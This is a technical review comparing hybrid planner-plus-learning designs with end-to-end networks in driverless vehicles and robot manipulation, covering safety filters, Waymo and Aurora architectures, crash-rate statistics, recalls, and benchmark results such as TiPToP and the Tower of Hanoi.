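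Training with the filter can solve both problems. A robot that stands in front of the pillar earns no reward, so training favors going around it. But the policy may learn to depend on the filter. If the policy commands 3 m/s near a wall and the filter reduces that to 0.5 m/s, the robot earns the same reward as if the policy had commanded 0.5 m/s. The reward therefore gives the policy no training signal to command a lower speed, and without the filter the robot would drive into the wall at 3 m/s.

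Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, because even punishing the policy for each unsafe proposal doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will never make one. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues found that a policy trained with only a filter got markedly worse when they removed the filter. Policies trained with both a filter and a reward for staying safe performed much better after its removal, and a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

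Removing the filter reduces computation on the robot but also removes the safety guarantee, because the policy's safe behavior is only as reliable as its training.

The driving networks in the nuPlan comparison all learned without the rules that later select among their proposed paths. They may therefore waste proposals on paths that the rules will reject, and training them with the rules in place could raise the hybrid's score further. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest letting the rules influence how PLUTO's network generates paths, so that the rules can still help when every finished proposal is unusable.

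## What do driverless vehicles on public roads show?

Some vehicles on public roads use the design that raised scores on nuPlan, in which a network proposes a path and a separate step checks it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a large driverless fleet with this kind of check, and Aurora has built a related system for lorries. Tesla has moved much closer to using a single network. These companies' safety records are evidence from real traffic, but it is hard to tell how much the planner affects them.

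### How Waymo's cars choose a path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned system with three parts. One network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for quick reactions. A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road that still has a clear lane. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Training signals pass through all three, so the system is end-to-end in a loose sense.

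But the networks also produce an explicit list of objects and a map of the lanes, which make it possible to check a path while the car is driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and can override the network.

Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so part of the check may be learned. Neither document lists the rules, gives the share of paths the layer rejects, or explains what the car does after a rejection. Waymo's system is therefore a hybrid, but outsiders cannot tell whether its check provides a formal guarantee like the one Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) offers.

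### Aurora's "Verifiable AI"

Aurora's co-founder Chris Urmson writes in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024) that some driving skills are hard to state as rules, such as changing lanes into a small gap. Another driver slows slightly, perhaps to make room, and no short list of conditions can determine whether to go. Traffic law does contain some very clear rules, such as stopping at red lights. Aurora trains its system on expert drivers for the skills that are hard to specify, and writes the clear rules into it as invariants, properties that must hold at every step.

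Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains how the two fit together. Many times a second, the system proposes a broad set of possible manoeuvres, leaving out any that a lorry could not physically perform. It then ranks them with a learned reward r and follows the best one. In the standard form of the method that Bagnell names, the reward determines how likely an expert would be to choose a path y in a given scene:

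P(y | scene) = exp(r(y, scene)) / Σ exp(r(y′, scene)),

where the sum runs over all the proposals y′. Training adjusts r until the paths that experts really drove are as probable as possible. Where no expert has met a situation, staff label simulated scenes instead, marking one manoeuvre as better than another.

Engineers enforce most invariants at the ranking stage. Suppose a light has just turned red, and the training data include too many drivers who carried on:

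| Proposal | Learned reward | Probability | Permitted by the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | 2 | 72% | No |
| Brake smoothly to the line | 1 | 27% | Yes |
| Brake as hard as possible | −2 | 1% | Yes |

With the learned ranking alone, the lorry would run the light. With the invariant, it brakes smoothly, because the learned reward still determines which of the two permitted options it takes. Bagnell says that many invariants cover very rare events, such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway, for which expert recordings may not exist or may show experts making mistakes.

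"Verifiable" here means only that engineers can check whether a chosen path satisfies the invariants, given what the system believes about the scene. If the system mistakes a red light for a green one, the red-light invariant doesn't apply and the lorry drives on. Neither Urmson nor Bagnell presents a formal proof or a measured failure rate, and their descriptions date from 2024, so details may have changed.

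### Tesla and the other developers

Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced everything between the cameras and the controls, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules. They write that the latest version "potentially" combines several models, so outsiders are partly guessing about its structure. They also do not make clear whether a separate check can overrule the network, for example to brake in an emergency.

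Nvidia, which supplies driving software to carmakers, announced in January 2026 that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would run a classical safety system beside an end-to-end network. The CLA's software is therefore also a hybrid. Mobileye relies more on engineered parts and promotes RSS as a formal check on the output of the learned parts. Wayve and Waabi describe their systems as end-to-end, and Waabi says its system is also interpretable and verifiable.

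Bagnell (2024) points out in *AI Transparency* that some people call a system "end-to-end" if training signals can reach every part, even if the parts have separate tasks. Such a system could still have a rule-based check at the end, so the label alone is not very informative.

### The argument over pure end-to-end driving

Urmson expects developers of pure end-to-end systems to keep patching one bad habit after another. For example, a network that imitates people learns to roll through stop signs, so engineers add code that forces a stop. They then add more code for the next bad habit, and so on until nobody can maintain the system. Urmson predicts that systems sold as end-to-end will not be end-to-end in practice.

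Bagnell's main argument is that explicit internal predictions make faults easier to find. If a vehicle fails to move off at a green light, engineers can use those predictions to ask whether the system missed the light, misread its colour, wrongly expected another car to run a red light, or made a bad decision from correct information. With a single undivided network, they can only collect more examples, retrain and hope that this fixes the fault.

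Bagnell adds that separate parts need much less test data. If a traffic light can appear in 100 ways and the surrounding traffic in 1,000, testing each part separately takes 1,100 cases and testing every combination takes 100,000. This saving depends on the parts not affecting each other, but sometimes they do. A tall lorry can hide the light, and a test of the light detector that ignores traffic would miss that failure.

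Waymo also warns that faults inside a pure end-to-end system are hard to understand. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Both companies sell the kind of system they recommend, so their preference is not independent evidence.

Nebot and Berrio Perez also set out the case for end-to-end learning, which is that the list of unusual situations never ends. Engineers can spend years writing rules for cases that people handle without thinking. A network trained on millions of hours of driving learns reasonable responses to roadworks and emergency vehicles without anyone programming them, and joint training lets it keep whatever information helps with driving instead of reducing everything to a list of objects. Developers can also correct bad habits without adding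 code at the output, either by removing bad drivers from the training data, as Tesla did with rolling stops, or by using reinforcement learning to reward legal and cautious behaviour.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Waymo also prefers a few large models to what it calls "brittle human priors", and Bagnell concedes that built-in structure would be unnecessary with unlimited data and computing power. They disagree about how close current systems are to having enough of both. Bagnell reports that Aurora built and extensively tested fully end-to-end versions of its own system. Results from those tests could help answer the question, but he gives no scores.

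### Crash rates

Waymo has by far the most useful public safety record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
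| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the crash reports behind them are public, and earlier results have passed peer review. In a *Traffic Injury Prevention* paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The figures to June 2026 are 93% and 96%, so the advantage has held while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

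An independent study also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined reports from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contacts in those years, whereas people often don't report real crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

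The two sets of results differ a lot by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists the figures in the middle column:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

IIHS had few crashes to analyze in Austin. In San Francisco, part of the gap probably comes from the human baseline, which Waymo weights toward the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Busy central districts have more crashes. The two columns also cover different years and kinds of crash, so neither shows that the other is wrong. But the size of the benefit depends on how the baseline is set.

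Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Other choices are harder to correct for. An older version of Waymo's safety page says that the baseline cannot account for time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not drive on freeways during the IIHS study, and that empty cars put fewer people at risk of injury. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), but this probably explains only a small part of the reduction, because airbag deployments depend less on how many people are in the car and fell by just as much as injury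 crashes.

There is no comparable record for a pure end-to-end system. IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate for any other company. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat and staff who could intervene remotely. In privately owned Teslas, the human driver must supervise at all times. Any crash rate for the robotaxis or the private cars would therefore reflect both the network and the people supervising it.

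### Failures that led to recalls

Waymo's recalls give a better idea of how individual decisions go wrong. A recall here is usually a software update for the whole fleet, and Waymo files a report on each one with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

The clearest failure of decision-making involved floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a fast road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through and then slow down without stopping, so perception had worked at least in part. NHTSA reports that, as a temporary remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the limits on the weather in which its cars may operate. People wrote these limits, like the earlier rule about the stopped van, to keep a system away from situations it handles badly.

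School buses caused a different problem. American drivers must usually stay behind a bus while its red lights are flashing, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped correctly and then set off again too soon. The report also mentions that Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, so two desirable behaviours may have conflicted. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo installed it.

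Roadworks have caused the most serious trouble. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco on 18 May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA records that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

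Three more Waymo cars then entered a closed section of Highway 101, and California banned the company from its freeways starting 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also paused freeway driving elsewhere and filed a new recall, but it was still developing a remedy in late November. The company says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the freeway closures.

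A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. In one case, a car was following an officer's signals when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car then had a collision. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

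Waymo's descriptions show that its validation layer, which is supposed to enforce traffic law, let some plain violations through. Waymo does not specify whether a written rule or a learned network made each mistake. Even a rule as simple as a ban on entering closed lanes has no effect if the car does not recognise the closure, and it may not help if the system ranks another danger higher.

These recalls also weaken Urmson's argument a little. Waymo has an explicit checking layer and still needed more than one fix for how its cars handle school buses and roadworks, so hybrid systems also need repeated fixes. They may need fewer than end-to-end systems, but nobody has published the figures needed to compare.

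### Why these records cannot isolate the planner

Waymo's low crash rate shows that a hybrid system can drive more safely than the average person on the streets it serves, but it doesn't show that the hybrid design is the reason. Waymo's cars have sensors that cover every direction, and their driving is never impaired by alcohol, fatigue or distraction. A pure end-to-end network with the same sensors would share these advantages.

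About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This suggests that the cars are very good at not hitting the vehicle ahead, which is the purpose of the following-distance rule in RSS. But a network with good forecasts and quick reactions could also achieve this.

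Comparing Waymo with Tesla would have further problems even if both published their mileage. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. The companies also differ in the streets and speeds they allow, how much their remote staff help, and whether somebody in the car can intervene. If Tesla had twice as many crashes per mile, the missing lidar could explain the difference just as well as the missing checking layer. Lorries differ even more from robotaxis because they drive mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile but more severe.

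### How many miles would show a lower death rate?

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are so rare that even a fleet of thousands of cars takes years to measure them. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND worked this out from an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If λ is the death rate per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving m miles without one is

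P(no deaths) = e^(−λm).

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers, this chance has to be at most 5% for a fleet with the human rate. Therefore

m ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A single death raises the requirement considerably:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
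| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the first figure, but reaching it would not settle the question. The company's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and any of those three or so crashes could move Waymo down the table. The American average also includes motorways and country roads, where people drive faster than in San Francisco. If the human death rate on Waymo's streets were half the national average, every figure in the table would double. And the total mileage covers many versions of the software, so it is weak evidence about the latest one.

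Injury crashes are far more common, so the evidence about them is already strong. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would pass the same test by driving less than a million miles without one.

### A fairer test within one fleet

A company could learn much more about the planner by changing only that part of its own vehicles. Waymo could give half of its cars the usual validation layer and switch it off in the other half, chosen at random each day. Sensors, maps, streets, remote staff and reporting rules would then be the same on average. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the injury crash rates of the two halves, a standard approximation for the miles needed in each half is

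m ≈ 7.84 · (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, and with its current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for the cars with the layer, the test would take this long:

| Injury crashes without the layer | Total miles needed | Time needed |
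|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 70 million | 4 months |
| 50% more | 234 million | 14 months |
| 20% more | 1.29 billion | More than 6 years |

Nobody should remove a safety check from driverless cars to measure how many more people get hurt. Safety drivers would make such a test less dangerous, but they would also prevent many of the crashes it is meant to count.

Waymo could get much of the same information from its driving logs. Whenever the layer rejects a path, a simulator can run the scene twice, once with the rejected path and once with what the car did instead. Waymo could then publish the number of rejections per million miles, and how many prevented a collision or caused unnecessary braking. The simulated traffic is the weak point, because two attempts to make it realistic on nuPlan gave opposite results for some planners. Even so, this would be a much closer comparison than one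 between Waymo and Tesla.

This would measure only the value of the check. To find how much performance the hand-written planner itself loses, a company would have to run it and a learned planner on the same perception, as Look did in simulation, or compare a hybrid with an end-to-end network on the same vehicles. Aurora has already built both kinds of system. It could run both on the same motorway routes with safety drivers and count how often the drivers had to take over, preferably without telling the drivers which system was in control.

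## Do robots handle objects better with a planner?

Robot arms are easier to compare directly than cars, because a planner and an end-to-end policy can attempt the same task and a failed grasp injures nobody. Handling objects also tends to need more planning than following a road. A robot packing a lunchbox has to choose which object to move first, how to grip it and where to put it down, and an early choice can make a later one impossible. But objects can slip, bend and have awkward shapes, which a planner's model may leave out.

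### How TiPToP turns a picture into a plan

Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, present a hybrid system that does task and motion planning from camera images and needs no robot demonstrations. In their main example, somebody asks a robot arm to "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". Two packets of these crackers lie among similar snacks, and a soda can blocks access to one of them. TiPToP works in six steps:

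1. A camera on the robot's wrist takes one pair of images. One network estimates how far away each visible point is, and another suggests ways to grip the objects.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, names the objects and turns the request into a symbolic goal: one packet is on the left tray and the other is on the right tray.
3. The program builds a rough 3D shape for each object by stretching a surface around its visible points, which fills in any hollows.
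4. A symbolic planner lists sequences of steps that lead to the goal. The shortest ones take each packet straight to its tray, and longer ones also move the can.
5. For each sequence, an optimiser starts with a large batch of possible grips, placements and arm positions. It adjusts them until some avoid collisions, leave the objects stable and stay within the arm's reach. If it can't find any, it tries the next sequence.
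6. A motion planner computes the arm's path, and the robot follows it to the end without taking another picture.

The symbolic planner and the optimiser depend on each other. The symbolic model allows the robot to pick up a packet blocked by a can. Only the optimiser detects that the can obstructs every grip, and it then finds a solution for a longer sequence in which the robot moves the can aside first.

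### TiPToP against a vision-language-action model

Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that had trained on 350 hours of demonstrations on the same robot platform. Unlike TiPToP, the VLA keeps looking while it moves. Both systems received the same instruction and starting arrangement in each of 28 scenes, for 165 trials per system:

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID | Performance cost of the planner |
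|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: move one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 | +12.5 points |
| Distractors: the same amid clutter | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 | −33.3 points |
| Semantic: "pick up the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 | −40.0 points |
| Multi-step: clear an obstacle, pack a tray | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 | −42.5 points |
| All | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 | −26.1 points |

The VLA's lead on simple tasks comes from a single scene, in which the robot had to put a banana in a bin. TiPToP failed all ten attempts because its rough 3D model of the banana filled in the curve, while the VLA succeeded nine times. On the remaining simple tasks, TiPToP succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts and the VLA in 18 of 30.

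The evidence for TiPToP's large lead on multi-step tasks is also limited. Nearly all of its multi-step successes came from one simulated scene, where it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the VLA in none, and from five scenes that its developers ran themselves, where it succeeded in 13 of 25 trials and the VLA in 3. A separate team at the University of Pennsylvania, some of whose members are co-authors of the paper, ran 15 of the 28 scenes. TiPToP succeeded in 42 of that team's 75 trials and the VLA in 27, but only one of the 15 scenes was a multi-step task, and there the VLA succeeded in 3 of 5 trials and TiPToP in 1.

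The Pennsylvania team ran all eight semantic scenes, so the result on those scenes is the most independent. However, the planner may have contributed little to it. To pick up the largest toy, a robot mainly has to work out which toy that is, and TiPToP uses Gemini for that. A fairer test would use Gemini to help both systems, for example by instructing the VLA to pick up the green dinosaur.

TiPToP was also faster in five of the six scenes that Shen and colleagues timed, and equally fast in the sixth. In the simplest cracker scene, it averaged 14.9 seconds, including 7 seconds of perception and planning. The VLA averaged 32.2 seconds and often hovered over an object or tried the same grasp again. These averages include only successful trials.

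### Why TiPToP fails

In a separate set of 173 trials, TiPToP failed 55 times, and Shen and colleagues traced each failure to one part of the system:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The robot missed or dropped the object | 31 |
| The 3D shape was wrong | 13 |
| The vision-language model missed or misplaced an object | 6 |
| The planner found no plan in time | 5 |

A perfect planner would have raised the success rate from 68% to at most 71%, while perfect grasping could have raised it to 86%. Most failures came from contact with the object, and the plan is based on the assumption that this contact will go well.

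A robot can recover from many of these failures by looking again and retrying. If each grasp works 90% of the time and a task needs seven grasps, the robot finishes 48% of the time without retries. Allowing one retry per grasp raises the success rate to 99% for each grasp and 93% for the task. In one scene with red cubes, the VLA succeeded five times out of five and TiPToP only once, partly because TiPToP could not retry a slipped grasp. Shen and colleagues suggest repeating perception and planning after each object, which would remove much of this disadvantage while keeping the planner.

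### MolmoSpaces: does training on similar scenes matter more?

Results from a much larger test are less favourable to the planner. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) introduces more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and a benchmark whose scores have a 0.96 correlation with scores on real robots. Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP on the benchmark's nine tasks that involve picking up or placing an object, with 1,000 attempts at each. They left out opening and closing tasks because TiPToP can't do them. An attempt counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal at any moment, even if it then spoils the result.

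| System | Type | Trained on this benchmark's kind of data? | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | VLA | Yes | 60.1% |
| TiPToP | Hybrid | No | 46.1% |
| WALL-OSS-0.5 | VLA | No | 41.3% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Network that predicts video and actions | No | 37.8% |
| π0.5-DROID | VLA | No | 13.6% |

The planner, TiPToP, scored 4.8 points higher than the best VLA without such training and 14.0 points lower than MolmoBot, which had it. MolmoBot's lead may be larger, because it has no reported score on one of the nine tasks and averages 68% on the other eight. But TiPToP beat every other system, including MolmoBot, at placing one object next to another (38.0% to 28.7%).

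WALL-OSS-0.5 scored three times as high as π0.5-DROID in these results, so the baseline in the 165 trials was weak by later standards. VLAs are improving quickly at these tasks. *Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search* (Kumar, 2026) announced TiPToP's result in May, when it was nearly double the next-best score among systems without MolmoBot's data.

TiPToP's lead over WALL-OSS-0.5 depends on the task. WALL-OSS-0.5 did better at the most basic picking task, by 73.8% to 68.7%. In a version with randomised cameras, TiPToP scored 47.8% and WALL-OSS-0.5 scored 30.1%. TiPToP uses its camera's exact position to convert camera images into positions in the room, so a new viewpoint should affect it less.

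### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi, a task that needs a correct sequence of moves. The player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one piece at a time, and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. In the paper, a simulated robot arm plays with numbered blocks. Three blocks take at least seven moves, and four take at least 15.

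The study compared three systems. The end-to-end policy was π0, an older vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. It was fine-tuned on 300 recorded runs and given only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". A second copy of π0 was trained on short commands such as "Pick the red block", and an external planner gave it a perfect plan one command at a time. In the hybrid, a PDDL planner chose the moves and small trained networks carried them out.

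| | Hybrid | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

The hybrid's advantage in the three-block result may come more from accuracy than from planning. If each move succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the robot completes n moves with probability pⁿ. For seven moves, this gives 0.87⁷, or 38%, for the end-to-end VLA and 0.99⁷, or 93%, for the hybrid. Both are close to the measured scores, so the difference on single moves is enough to explain the gap. Duggan and colleagues also found that the VLA failed mainly by missing its target positions, rather than by choosing the wrong moves. The hybrid's networks had an easier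 task, because each handled only one kind of movement and received the positions of only the relevant blocks.

Planning mattered more with four blocks. The same calculation predicts success rates of 86% for the hybrid and 12% for the VLA, but the VLA never succeeded. It had trained only on three-block games and apparently repeated the movements it learned from them. The hybrid had not trained on complete games at all, but its planner could work out a new sequence of moves from the same rules.

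The planner-guided VLA is the closest thing here to adding a planner to an end-to-end policy, and it did worse than the VLA without one. On the four-block puzzle, the plan correctly began by moving the top block to the middle area, but the VLA carried it to the right, as in the three-block game. It completed this step only when it accidentally dropped the block on the way. The result surprised Duggan and colleagues because the developers of π0 had found that breaking long tasks into commands helped. Duggan and colleagues suggest that each command covered too many different situations for the network to learn precise movements, while the end-to-end version had partly memorised the whole game.

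### Was the Hanoi test fair?

The puzzle suits a planner very well. It has a handful of objects, exact rules and no hidden information, so a short PDDL model can describe everything that matters. Unlike the VLAs, the hybrid also had help from an object detector that Duggan and colleagues trained to locate the blocks, and from people who labelled how its demonstrations fit together.

Lorang, Lu and colleagues explain this labelling in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. A person names the skill in each demonstration, compares pictures of the scene before and after it, and marks which pictures show the same situation. This produces a graph in which skills link situations. A solver then searches for the simplest PDDL model that would generate the same graph. Nobody has to write the rules by hand, but the method assumes that the graph is complete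 and correct. That is realistic for a few blocks but much less so for a kitchen, where two pictures rarely show exactly the same situation.

The VLA had some disadvantages. Physical Intelligence had already released a successor to π0, and its standard training script converted the recorded movements in a way that did not suit this data. Duggan and colleagues kept the script's default setting and report that turning the conversion off did not change the overall pattern. But the VLA had the advantage in training data. It trained on 300 runs that included complete three-block games, while the hybrid had only 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves.

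Training energy differs by a factor of 81, but the larger figure, 68.5 MJ, is only about 19 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars of electricity. The difference would matter more if a company had to retrain the network for each new task. For a robot that runs on a battery, the difference in energy use during operation may matter more. An attempt at the three-block puzzle took 0.83 kJ of computing energy with the hybrid and 7.96 kJ with the end-to-end VLA.

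### Household tasks with a supplied action model

The household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues leaves out grasping. It issues whole commands such as "open the fridge", which the simulator carries out. The language model is restricted to applicable actions as it writes each command.

A language model writes an action as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, the program works out which actions are applicable and rules out every token that could not continue one of them. The new probability of a token v is

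p′(v) = p(v) · c(v) / Σ p(w) · c(w),

where p is the model's original probability, c is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for all others, and the sum runs over all tokens w. Suppose the agent is standing in front of a closed fridge with an apple inside, and the model gives "take" a probability of 60%, "open" 30% and "walk" 10%. Taking the apple requires an open fridge, so "take" drops to zero, "open" rises to 75% and "walk" to 25%. Once the action is complete, the program updates the facts and repeats the process.

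Every finished plan is therefore valid under the PDDL model. For the plan to work in the home, the model and the collected facts must be right and stay right, because the agent does not recheck the facts while carrying out the plan. If somebody moves the apple in the meantime, the plan fails.

Albinhassan and colleagues compared this hybrid with direct policies, which look at the current image and choose one action at a time:

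| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 4 billion parameters | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Hybrid, 27 billion parameters | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct policy, 4 billion parameters | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct policy, 27 billion parameters | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct policy, Gemini-3-Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| Hybrid's facts, free planning in text, 27 billion parameters | 59.0% | 16.9% |

The smallest hybrid beat a direct policy almost seven times its size by 32.0 points in VirtualHome and 63.4 points in ALFWorld. The last row helps show where this advantage comes from. In it, the 27-billion-parameter model received the facts that the hybrid had collected and reasoned its way to a plan without restriction or search. It scored 40.0 points lower than the hybrid in VirtualHome and 78.6 points lower in ALFWorld. Since both had the same perception, the planning stage accounts for nearly all of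 the difference.

A stronger direct policy gains less from a planner. Gemini-3-Flash came within 3.5 points of the smallest hybrid in VirtualHome, where plans have at most eight steps, but was almost 40 points behind it in ALFWorld, where plans can have up to 30 steps.

The conditions strongly favoured the hybrid. The researchers supplied the PDDL model, and a simple program translated each goal from the benchmark's symbolic description, so the hybrid never had to interpret a vague request. Objects also never slip in the simulator, which removed the problem that caused most of TiPToP's failures. A household robot with this planner would still need reliable skills for opening the fridge and gripping the apple.

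### The same network with and without symbolic steps

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds symbolic steps to a VLA that controls the arm directly. A program splits an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into pick, place and close, and gives the network one step at a time. It moves on only when a trained classifier marks the step complete and, for steps that involve a grasp, the gripper's state is consistent with that. For example, the robot cannot leave the pick step until its fingers have closed on something. Because the program takes the steps from the instruction's wording and does not search for them, the paper tests a symbolic structure rather than a full planner.

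| Test | VLA alone | With symbolic steps |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four sets of simulated tasks | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| The long tasks within LIBERO | 29.3% | 42.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes and wording | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| Real robot arm, 100 trials each | 40% | 60% |

Both versions trained on only five demonstrations per task, and the symbolic version scored higher in every test. But its lead on long tasks could easily be luck, because scores varied widely and Zhu and colleagues trained each version only three times, from different random starting points. On those tasks, the symbolic version averaged 45.3% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, and the plain version averaged 29.5% with a standard deviation of 25.6 points.

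Much of the gain may also come from training. The symbolic version practised in simulation and learned from its own successes, which added 12.4 points on the long tasks, while tracking the steps during a run added only 2.6. On the real robot, the symbolic version did 20 points better even when it only had to pick something up, a task with no sequence of steps to track.

In *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) offer a clearer test of whether symbols help a robot cope with longer tasks. They trained small networks on tasks with three objects and tested them on tasks with one to ten. All of the networks received object positions directly rather than images. In one block-moving task, a plain network never succeeded, one that also received symbolic facts succeeded 33% of the time, and their own system, BISON, succeeded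 99% of the time. BISON learns symbolic rules from demonstrations, such as "if you are holding an object at its destination, put it down", and a network carries out the actions the rules select.

Some versions with a conventional planner instead of learned rules did about as well as BISON on the blocks. But in an environment with hidden objects, the planners failed completely, while BISON succeeded about 65% of the time. PDDL counts missing facts as false, whereas BISON's rules treat them as unknown. Chen and colleagues also tested two versions of a small VLA. Neither completed any tasks, but both had to work from images.

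### Cloth and other hard-to-model objects

All of these experiments used solid objects and a few well-defined actions. Engineers can extend such a system quickly. Shen and colleagues took less than a day to add whiteboard wiping to TiPToP, using two new kinds of symbolic fact, one planning action and one controller. Folding a shirt would be much harder to add. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFolDeX* that cloth keeps changing shape, hides parts of itself, tangles and responds differently after every contact.

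Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have rapidly improved at folding clothes. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), π0 folded T-shirts with a success rate above 80%, and its successor π0.5 folded clothes in homes it had never seen. But developers have measured this on a narrow range of garments, and nobody has yet shown it for thin, slippery or layered fabrics. π0.5 also works through a series of steps, such as "pick up the left sleeve", but a network proposes them without any program searching over their effects.

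Another model, *DeMaVLA* (2026), learns to fold clothes from random starting positions. Its training data include corrections that people made when the robot failed, so it has examples of how to recover from a mistake.

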